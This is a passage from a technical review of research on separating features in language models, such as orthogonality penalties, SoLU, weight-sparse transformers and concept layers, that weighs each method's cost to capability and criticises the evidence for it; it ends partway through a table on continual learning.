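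Each step can enlarge the error only by a limited amount. A stretches a vector by at most a factor ‖A‖, and the softmax passes on at most half of any change in the scores. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance σ², the average squared error in the output probabilities is at most

½‖A‖² (n − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the self-coherence of the dictionary. The term with Kσ² comes from interference that was there before the intervention, and the term with δ² from the intervention itself. Both shrink in proportion to μ.

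The bound explains why less overlap should help, but it doesn't show that interventions in Gemma are isolated. The factor (n − 1)μ is an average feature's total squared overlap with all the others. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this factor is at least 27 by the Welch bound. Even at that minimum, the δ² term allows a squared error 55 times as large as ¼‖A‖²δ², the biggest effect the intervention could have had on the probabilities.

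The bound is this loose partly because it assumes that nothing filters out small interference. The nonlinear layers of a real network can filter it out, and the SAE itself discards all but 20 latents. In a small simulation with 12 features in eight dimensions, the errors were well below the bound but grew with self-coherence.

### Swapping names in math problems

The four versions of Gemma did not differ significantly in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. If anything, accuracy rose slightly with λ. All four scored just below the 66% to 78% that other researchers had reported for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data.

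For the interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 problems about men. Whenever the latent for the original name became active, they set it to zero and activated the latent for another name with a strength of 200. With 12 original names, 11 replacements and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 62.2% of them without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

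The swap succeeded more often, but an isolated intervention must also leave everything else unchanged. Two other measures track unintended changes. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the original answer that reappears, in the same order, after the swap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the latents the model used differ between the two answers.

| Penalty λ | ROUGE-L recall | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
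|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gave the best result on both measures. The two milder ones did worse than no penalty, by a larger margin than the strictest one improved on it. Miller and colleagues trained one model for each λ, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

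The 3,960 cases are also not fully independent, because they share twelve replacement names. Each name accounts for a twelfth of the cases, or 8.3 percentage points of accuracy, so two names that worked in one model and failed in the other could be enough to explain the 12.7-point improvement. The paper's answer key is also wrong for at least two of the 30 problems. For example, it gives 27 minutes as a man's wait for his train, when the correct answer is 145. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of every version that solves these problems correctly.

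### Animals, places and a second model

The researchers repeated the experiment with five animals and five places:

| Strength of 200 | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after swapping animals | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| New animal mentioned | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Problems solved after swapping places | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| New place mentioned | 60.0% | 56.4% |

The gain of almost ten points for animals could come from just two problems, since there were only 16 animal problems. For places, the penalty did not help with either task. Miller and colleagues point out that a place often doesn't matter to the solution, so the model may not mention it. The results on side effects were also mixed. With animals, the strictest penalty preserved more of the answer but did not clearly change which latents the model used. With places it was the other way around.

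Using the same strength for every model may also distort the comparison. At a strength of 20, the strictest model mentioned the new animal in 73% of cases, compared with 78% for the model trained without the penalty. At 300, the figures were 91% and 80%. At their best strengths, the two models were nearly equal, at 94% and 92%. We would expect this pattern if a given strength pushed the strictest model less far. The penalty could have this effect because shortening the directions reduces their dot products, just as pulling them apart does. For names, the strictest model's advantage also appeared at strengths of 100, 150 and 300, but the evidence would be more convincing if each model had been tested at its own best strength.

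The second model, Llama 3.2 1B, had an SAE with 14,336 latents after layer 12 of 16. Again, the model used the new name more often as λ increased, and with the two stricter penalties it also dropped the old name more reliably. Accuracy looked somewhat lower under those penalties. The difference was not significant, but with only 180 cases, a loss of several points would be hard to detect. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that the penalties improve swaps than that they leave accuracy intact.

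### Was there really no cost?

Gemma still used superposition after this training, since 65,536 directions can't all be orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions. Random directions would exceed the smallest possible self-coherence by only about 4%, so the penalty can't make the dictionary much more orthogonal than random directions would be. It can mainly remove the extra overlap that arises when an SAE learns related concepts. Some of that overlap may be useful, like the overlap between the names of neighboring months, and the penalty does not distinguish it from harmful overlap.

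With the strictest penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many latents as without it, according to the paper's appendix. The lost latents may have been redundant, or they may have stood for concepts that rarely matter in grade-school math. GSM8K scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a model still knows about obscure people or can write in French. Miller and colleagues suspect that a strict penalty inevitably leaves some latents unused.

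The math result is also less precise than "no significant difference" suggests. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy of about 65%, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. MetaMathQA also includes rewritten versions of GSM8K's training problems, so the training prepared the model better for this test than for the others.

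More importantly, all four versions of Gemma had an SAE in the middle, including the one without a penalty. The experiment therefore measures the cost of making the SAE's directions more orthogonal, but not the cost of forcing the model to use an SAE in the first place. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured that cost on general tests. They inserted an SAE into three sizes of Gemma 2 and then used LoRA to bring the model's predictions back toward the original ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the scores were:

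| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

In the 2B model, LoRA recovered less than a third of the loss. The damage could be greater in Miller and colleagues' version. Chen and colleagues adapted the model on general text, and most of their SAEs kept about 50 to 70 latents active. Miller and colleagues adapted it on math problems and kept only 20 latents active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an SAE for a neighboring layer of the same model needs at least 200 active latents to avoid mixing features.

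Adapting a model to an SAE can improve interventions even without an orthogonality penalty. After Chen and colleagues adapted a model this way, steering with a latent for Donald Trump raised the probability of matching text more than before, with little change on unrelated text. This doesn't explain the improvement that Miller and colleagues found, since they adapted all four versions. But someone who only wants better steering may get some of the benefit without the penalty.

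Miller and colleagues also constrained only one layer. The 13 layers after it add their outputs to the residual stream, and those outputs can still overlap. Constraining more layers in the same way would require more SAEs, whose errors build up quickly. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues measured a prediction loss of 7.83 nats. LoRA reduced it to 2.78, which was still higher than the 2.45 they reached with three SAEs.

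Finally, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the swaps were easy to isolate because the answer to a math problem doesn't depend on anyone's name. A harder test would be to replace "twice a week" with "three times a week" in the problem about Mike's letters. The answer should then change from 624 pages to 936, and nothing else should change. Success would show that we can alter one part of a model's reasoning while the rest responds correctly. The current experiment shows that a model can learn to work through a more orthogonal dictionary on a narrow task without a large additional loss, but it provides little evidence about the effect on general ability.

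### Decorrelation during preference training

Yan, Xiang and colleagues had earlier added a decorrelation penalty to a different kind of training. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. They added the penalty

0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

where z contains normalized activations from one layer and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero if the rows of z are at right angles to one another.

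They trained three Llama models on three tasks: continuing toxic text without adding more toxicity, replacing a negative thought with a positive one, and giving an answer that doesn't flatter the user's views. GPT-3.5 judged the outputs. The percentages of acceptable answers, first with ordinary DPO and then with the penalty, were:

| Model | Toxicity | Negative thoughts | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
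| Llama 2 7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

The penalty helped in all nine cases, by 7.5 points on average. Some of the tests were probably small, though. All of Llama 3's flattery scores are multiples of 1/45, so its gain there may be two additional answers. The results also depended strongly on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks, so the new method had an extra setting to tune.

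The penalty probably did not separate features. Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs. This equals the separation between features only if every input contains exactly one feature. Suppose the features for French, cooking and football have orthogonal directions. A French text about cooking then has the activations (1, 1, 0) and a French text about football has (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5 because both are in French. A penalty that pushes these activations apart weakens the French feature they share.

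In the extreme case, every input would be at right angles to every other, and the whitening theorem would rule out generalization. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 in a single layer stays far from that extreme. Yan and colleagues call zzᵀ a feature correlation matrix, so they may have meant it to compare coordinates instead of inputs. But even uncorrelated coordinates can represent overlapping features, as the pentagon shows.

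Yan and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on superposition. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers without limit, so with little data it tends to overfit. The penalty keeps the activations more varied, which could slow the overfitting. That fits their observation that decorrelation rose early in training and then fell, but more slowly with the penalty.

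### Gains from inhibiting monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, made the opposite recommendation. They noticed that switching off a neuron for French harmed small language models more than large ones, and suggested that large models perform better partly because they rely less on monosemantic neurons. The difference could also arise because a large model has several neurons for French, so losing one matters less.

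To find monosemantic neurons during training, they looked for rare, large activations. Their score for a neuron with the current activation z is

(z − average)² / variance

where the average and variance come from earlier inputs. In each batch, their method takes the neuron with the highest score and replaces its activation with its average, so that later layers have to rely on other neurons. It also reverses the gradient so that the neuron itself learns to respond less strongly. Without this reversal, training would make the neuron respond even more strongly.

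The gains were small. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. The three image classifiers improved by 0.2 points or less before tuning, and the largest didn't improve at all. Two simpler methods, which by the researchers' measurements made neurons slightly more monosemantic, often did about as well. On one image classifier, all three methods scored 83.4%, compared with 83.2% for the original. So the benefit may come from disrupting dominant neurons during training, whether or not they become less monosemantic.

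Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining in a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps, and penalized the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers. Accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about 2% in relative terms. When prompts contained no examples, more than half of the gain in the two smaller models came from the ARC-Challenge test. These models scored only 17% to 20% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Also without examples in the prompt, switching off random neurons helped the 410-million model as much as the penalty did.

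Whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons depends on how monosemanticity is measured. Wang and colleagues found lower monosemanticity scores in larger Pythia models. Yan and colleagues used a different measure, based on a neuron's input weights and bias, and found no consistent relationship with model size. For example, the two largest GPT-2 models they tested appeared more monosemantic than a smaller one.

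### How both can be right

Yan and colleagues recommend encouraging monosemanticity and Wang and colleagues recommend inhibiting it, but their results are compatible. Yan and colleagues made the activations for different inputs less alike, while Wang and colleagues changed how strongly single neurons respond. A network could spread each concept over several neurons and still give different texts more distinct activation patterns.

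Neither change has to affect the overlap between features. In the earlier example, two independent features lie on the axes of two neurons. If each is active on 1% of inputs with a strength of 1, the first feature's neuron gets a monosemanticity score of 99 when that feature becomes active. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the highest score in the same situation is about 51. A method that inhibits monosemantic neurons would favor the rotated version, although the features are still orthogonal.

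The kind of data may matter too. In the larger toy network that Zhang and colleagues tested, monosemantic features gave better classification only under noise, while features in superposition did better on clean data. This could help explain why Yan and colleagues saw larger gains, since preference datasets are often small and easy to overfit. It doesn't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues also improved BERT by fine-tuning it on limited data. Measuring the angles between known features before and after training would be necessary to find out whether orthogonality itself caused any of these gains.

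## What does it cost to build a language model with separated concepts from the start?

Most of the methods in the last section changed models that had already learned overlapping features. Designing a model for separation can change how it organizes concepts from the first training step. The designs researchers have tried range from needing almost no extra resources to needing about a thousand times as many as an ordinary model, and those that need few extra resources usually still allow features to overlap.

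### An activation function that favors single neurons

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, whose neurons process each token separately. A few months before they published their toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the feedforward layers with one they called SoLU:

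SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax turns the list into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature lies on one of them, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread over all four, the input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter as long. This favors features that each have their own neuron. It also discourages harmless arrangements, such as two orthogonal features rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

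SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then eliminated this loss by adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed spread. With LayerNorm, models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

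To test whether neurons were still interpretable, evaluators who didn't know which model each neuron came from spent a minute or two looking at the text that activated it most strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share that passed from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that increase is about five neurons, which could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so competition between neurons explains only part of the gain.

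LayerNorm may also have let superposition back in. SoLU weakens spread-out features when the softmax divides by its total, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × eˣ)

A feature could therefore pass through SoLU as tiny activations, which LayerNorm then enlarges. One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the result is what we would expect if small activations carried overlapping features. The evaluators looked only at strong activations, which could miss these features, and Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about that measure for this reason.

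The 30–50% penalty is the closest thing to a measurement of how much one concept per neuron hurts a language model. It may be too high, because some of it may have come from problems with activation scale and training, which Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm to reduce. The toy networks that gave features their own neurons did so at equal loss, but they had more neurons than features, which a language model probably doesn't.

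### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at most points inside each layer.

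Each neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every channel, or coordinate, of the residual stream, while a neuron in a weight-sparse model may read from fewer than ten. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up too many connections, so training favors concentrating each concept in a few channels.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and channels with the connections between them) that could solve it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the weight-sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one with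 no restriction on its weights) with the same loss on ordinary code.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One channel detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full weight-sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's size is, because the prediction could have failed.

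The separation was still incomplete in circuits for harder tasks, where some concepts were spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in these models, or that the models may need to be much wider.

### Sparse weights are not the same as orthogonal features

Weight sparsity is a different constraint from orthogonality because it limits the number of connections rather than the angles between features. For example, the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 need three nonzero weights, one fewer than the orthogonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,048 orthogonal features need only 2,048 nonzero weights if each has its own channel. A general rotation raises this to about four million but creates no interference.

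Weight sparsity is still relevant to the cost of separation, because the arrangement with the fewest weights gives each concept its own channel, which makes the concepts exactly orthogonal. In a forum comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says the main advantage is being certain that there are no "interference weights", which connect unrelated features. But a model can separate only as many concepts as it has channels, so it has to be wider. If a dense model uses superposition to imitate a larger sparse network, Gao and colleagues are training something like that larger network directly.

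Their setup makes separation easier than it would be in most language models. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, and most of the models have 2,048 dimensions, so each token could have its own direction. In ordinary language models, tokens far outnumber dimensions.

### A thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same total size made circuits smaller but increased the loss on ordinary code. Circuits also became smaller when they widened the model without changing the number of nonzero weights, and the loss decreased.

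A wider model can do better with the same number of nonzero weights because there are more possible positions for them. Specifying the positions takes about 5 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in ten is nonzero, and about 11 bits if one in a thousand is. The positions can therefore store information that the values of the weights would otherwise have to store.

The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this compute may go to multiplying by zero. If the hardware processes every weight, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand performs a thousand multiplications for each useful one. Skipping the zeros is difficult because modern chips are fastest at multiplying dense matrices. On an Nvidia H100, the parts that do this are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Many neurons also stop responding during training,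 which wastes capacity, though better training methods might prevent this.

The factor of 100 to 1,000 partly reflects things other than separation, but it is the overhead anyone building such a model would face today. Gao and colleagues expect that unstructured sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Gao (writing as leogao, 2025) describes the goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and not a replacement for the largest models. Even that goal is far off, as Barez and colleagues still listed keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem in November 2026.

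The method can also help explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with linear "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where it should have written a double one. A second edit, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model loses no ability, but its features remain in superposition.

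### Do the small circuits match the model's computation?

A small circuit that solves a task may not be what the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple children's stories. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. But the circuit search also found things that were not in the original model.

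The search can apparently assemble a new behavior out of parts that do something else. In the clearest example, Drori searched for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this nonsense task from stories, yet a circuit of about 30 neurons and channels did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she" used about ten.

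Some parts also played different roles in the circuits than in the full model. One node was negative for women's names in a circuit but positive for men's names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name attended equally to every word.

Drori also tested sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The correct pronoun refers to the first name. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Many of the circuits did, and they were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

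Normalization contributes to the problem, much as it did with SoLU. Removing most of a network shrinks its activations, and the final normalization scales up whatever is left, so a circuit can look sufficient even if it supplies only a small part of the original signal. When Drori fixed the normalization at its original strength, the circuits became much larger.

In a reply below the post, a commenter apparently from Gao's team calls the evidence that parts change their roles "very crisp" and points out a difference in method. Drori set the discarded activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team replaced them with their averages and generally found that this gave smaller ones. Drori agrees that averages may be more faithful. Gao's team had already acknowledged in the original paper that their circuits did not pass a stricter test, in which the discarded activations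 take values from other texts instead of staying at their average.

These results make the sixteenfold reduction weaker evidence that the model's own computation is simpler. They don't show that weight-sparse training fails to separate concepts, and Drori attributes them to the search method rather than the training.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without searching for circuits. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model propose up to 100 short rules to describe those places.

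For example, removing one weight from Gao and colleagues' model increased its average loss by 0.00042. The proposed rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those words removed essentially all of the extra loss, and restoring it everywhere else removed none. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. The places it covered had to account for at least 75% of the effect, and the places it excluded for at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples.

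| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The share of weights that were interpretable was more than six times as large in the weight-sparse model as in the dense one. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because a dense model spreads its computation across about 50 times as many weights. Removing one therefore has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

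Most nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the weight-sparse models. Some may have a clear purpose that the rules couldn't express, since the rules could refer only to particular words and their neighbors. For example, a weight that matters whenever a text is about a person would fail the test. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. Still, the test shows that the advantage of weight-sparse models doesn't depend entirely on a flawed search for circuits.

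### Separation in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already have a form of separation, which companies adopted for efficiency. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the model's many smaller networks, called experts. Features in different experts use different neurons, so they can't interfere with each other inside the experts.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) added experts to the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one example with 20 features, a six-dimensional dense network represented ten features, any of which could interfere with any other. A network with three two-dimensional experts represented eight features in total. Some of these overlapped within an expert, but none interfered with features in another expert.

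In a larger comparison, a dense network had 20 dimensions for 100 features, while mixture-of-experts networks divided the same number of dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension and the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08 at every level of sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. So at equal total size, less superposition came with worse reconstruction. But only a fifth or a quarter of the experts were active on each input, so the mixture-of-experts networks would compare better at equal compute.

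Chaudhari and colleagues also found that superposition decreased as they added experts, but their formula may exaggerate the decrease. As written, it averages over the experts and then divides by the number of active ones, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three networks. That division would lower the measured superposition for the networks with more experts even if their features overlapped just as much. It doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts, where only one expert was active.

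In a real transformer, the experts also share a residual stream, where their features can still overlap. Even if a mixture-of-experts model has cleaner neurons with no added drawbacks, editing a concept in the residual stream may therefore still be unsafe.

### Removing connections between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, simplified attention in models that had already finished pretraining. They gave each connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to

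minimize the expected number of open gates, while keeping the loss at or below a target

Training automatically increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss rises above the target. With the penalties in the last section, by contrast, researchers had to choose the strength in advance without knowing how much performance they would lose.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo, with 7 billion, kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. Explaining the models' behavior on test tasks required up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

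This method takes much less compute than weight-sparse training because it needs only some further training of an existing model. But it separates tokens rather than concepts, since each remaining connection still carries a whole vector of overlapping features from one token to another. The result shows that removing most of the connections between tokens can have little effect on a language model's performance, but we can't assume the same would be true of stopping features from sharing dimensions.

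### Language models with built-in concept layers

A more direct approach is to give a language model a list of concepts and require it to use them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, does this with a module that rewrites the model's activation vector h as

h̄ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + ε

The vectors Kᵢ stand for known concepts, which have human labels, and the Uⱼ for unknown ones, which the model learns by itself. The strengths kᵢ and uⱼ lie between 0 and 1. The residual ε is whatever the concepts don't capture. The model makes its predictions from h̄ and is also trained to recognize the known concepts in labeled passages.

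Guide Labs trained four families of models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. At each level of compute, the models with the module had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow with scale. This is the most useful comparison for any of the designs here because it holds compute equal and tests whether the gap grows.

Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for example, a model with a 1% higher loss needs about 22% more compute to close the gap.

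The company's largest model has 8 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports a higher average benchmark score than LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B with less training compute. This is weaker evidence, because those models date from 2023 and were trained on different data. A modern model without a concept module might have scored higher. The comparison shows that a model with concept layers can be useful, but it doesn't rule out that the layers reduce performance.

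The module also doesn't fully separate concepts. According to Guide Labs, over 84% of the contribution to each predicted token comes from the module. The rest presumably comes through the residual, which could carry overlapping features as LayerNorm did for SoLU. Some of the 84% may come from unknown concepts, which nobody has labeled.

The concepts also don't need orthogonal directions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based designs, including Guide Labs', in very small language models with 623 concepts and 128 dimensions. If each concept has a direction in that space, most must overlap with others. Guide Labs' design increased the number of parameters by 44%, from 4.21 million to 6.07 million. The percentage increase should be smaller in larger models, because a list of concept vectors grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network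 grows roughly with the square of the width.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains models to predict "concepts", which are codes for chunks of text, as well as single tokens. A GPT-2 Large model trained this way scored 41.1% on a word-prediction test, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary version. But the codes are internal summaries with no human labels, so the gain doesn't show that readable, separate concepts improve performance.

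### Comparing the designs

Each design restricts something different, so their costs are not directly comparable. None of the language-model experiments measured the angles between features.

| Design | Largest test | What it restricts | Loss of capability | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | 50 billion parameters | Features spread over several neurons | Like a model 30–50% smaller; almost none with LayerNorm | Under 1% |
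| Weight-sparse transformer | 14.8 million nonzero weights | Number of connections | Higher loss at the same total size | 100–1,000 times at equal capability |
| Mixture of experts | Toy network with 100 features | Which neurons an input can use | Loss higher by 0.03–0.08 at equal total size | None; only part of the network runs on each input |
| Sparse attention | 7 billion parameters | Connections between tokens | Loss higher by about 0.04 | Further training after pretraining |
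| Concept layers | 8 billion parameters | How information reaches the output | Small, constant gap at equal compute | Already included in the gap |

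## How does enforced orthogonality affect what a network learns next?

Developers keep training language models after pretraining to teach them new tasks, correct facts or change their behavior. Orthogonal concepts could make this safer, because training on a new concept would not alter the old ones. They could also make it harder, because the old concepts take up dimensions that new ones need, and because overlap helps a network apply what it learns about one concept to related ones. Most of the evidence comes from studies of orthogonal weights or weight updates, neither of which makes concepts orthogonal.

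### Ten dimensions with eight taken

Suppose a layer has ten dimensions, and eight orthogonal features span eight of them. If new features must be orthogonal to the old ones, they have to fit into the remaining two dimensions. Those two dimensions can hold two orthogonal features, or five if the new features may overlap with each other, as in the pentagon. If the new features may also overlap with the old ones, the layer can hold many more, but they will interfere with the original eight.

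We could also protect the old features by allowing only weight changes that respond to the two free dimensions. On average, an input in a random direction has 80% of its squared length in the eight reserved dimensions. Because only 20% is in the free dimensions, the weights have to change about 2.2 times as much to have the same effect on the output. If the input lies entirely in the reserved dimensions, the network can't learn a new response to it. For example, a network that represents a zebra only as a combination of its existing stripe and horse features couldn't learn a new response to zebras.

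### Weights, updates and concepts

The last restriction makes the updates for a new task orthogonal to what earlier tasks used, but it doesn't separate the features the network already has. Requiring orthogonal concepts is less restrictive in the zebra example, because a later layer could still read "stripes" and "horse" and write "zebra" in a free direction.

Other researchers make the weight matrices orthogonal, so that the rows of each matrix are at right angles to each other. A square matrix with orthogonal rows of length one only rotates or reflects the space, so features that overlapped still overlap by the same amount, at least until the next nonlinear function.

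### Keeping a network able to learn

Networks trained on one task after another often become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for every layer except the last:

λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²

The penalty is zero if the rows of W are orthogonal and each has squared length s. Such a matrix scales gradients equally in all directions, which should make the network easier to train.

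Tests of the penalty used small networks, usually with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that learned from rewards. In the largest test, a simulated robot arm had to learn ten tasks in a row, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, with a million steps for each. Across 20 such sequences, the penalty improved success rates more than any rival method. It also did best when the agent had to land a spacecraft, control a four-legged robot or find a goal in a grid of rooms. In the grid, agents with the penalty made progress almost every time the goal moved, while the others often got stuck at a success rate of zero.

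Enforced orthogonality seems to reduce what a network can express. With orthogonal weights, the output can't change quickly as the input changes. Chung and colleagues compensated for this by letting the network rescale each neuron's output, or all its inputs. Either addition helped the constrained networks but hurt the unconstrained ones, so the constraint had probably been limiting the network. Relaxing orthogonality itself did not help. When the researchers required it only within groups of neurons, performance fell with more groups.

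Penalizing only the angles between rows worked better than penalizing only their lengths, though doing both was best. Without the penalty, the rows usually became more alike during training, and the weights often ended up effectively using fewer than ten directions. This may be a symptom of poor learning rather than a cause, because networks that started with few directions did not necessarily learn worse.

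The study did not measure whether agents forgot earlier tasks. Small controllers like these may also need little superposition, so the result is better evidence about gradients than about concepts. Later researchers have replaced the penalty with periodic orthogonalization of the weights, according to *SingularClip* (2026).

### A separate subspace for each task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, made updates orthogonal. Their method, O-LoRA, gives each task its own LoRA adapter, which changes a layer's output from Wx to

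Wx + ABx

The columns of A are the directions in which the adapter can change the output. When the model learns a new task, O-LoRA freezes the old adapters and penalizes dot products between their columns and the new adapter's columns.

The researchers trained T5-large, a language model from Google, on a short benchmark of text-classification tasks and on a longer one with 15 tasks. The table shows the average accuracy on all tasks after the model had learned the last one:

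| Method | Short benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
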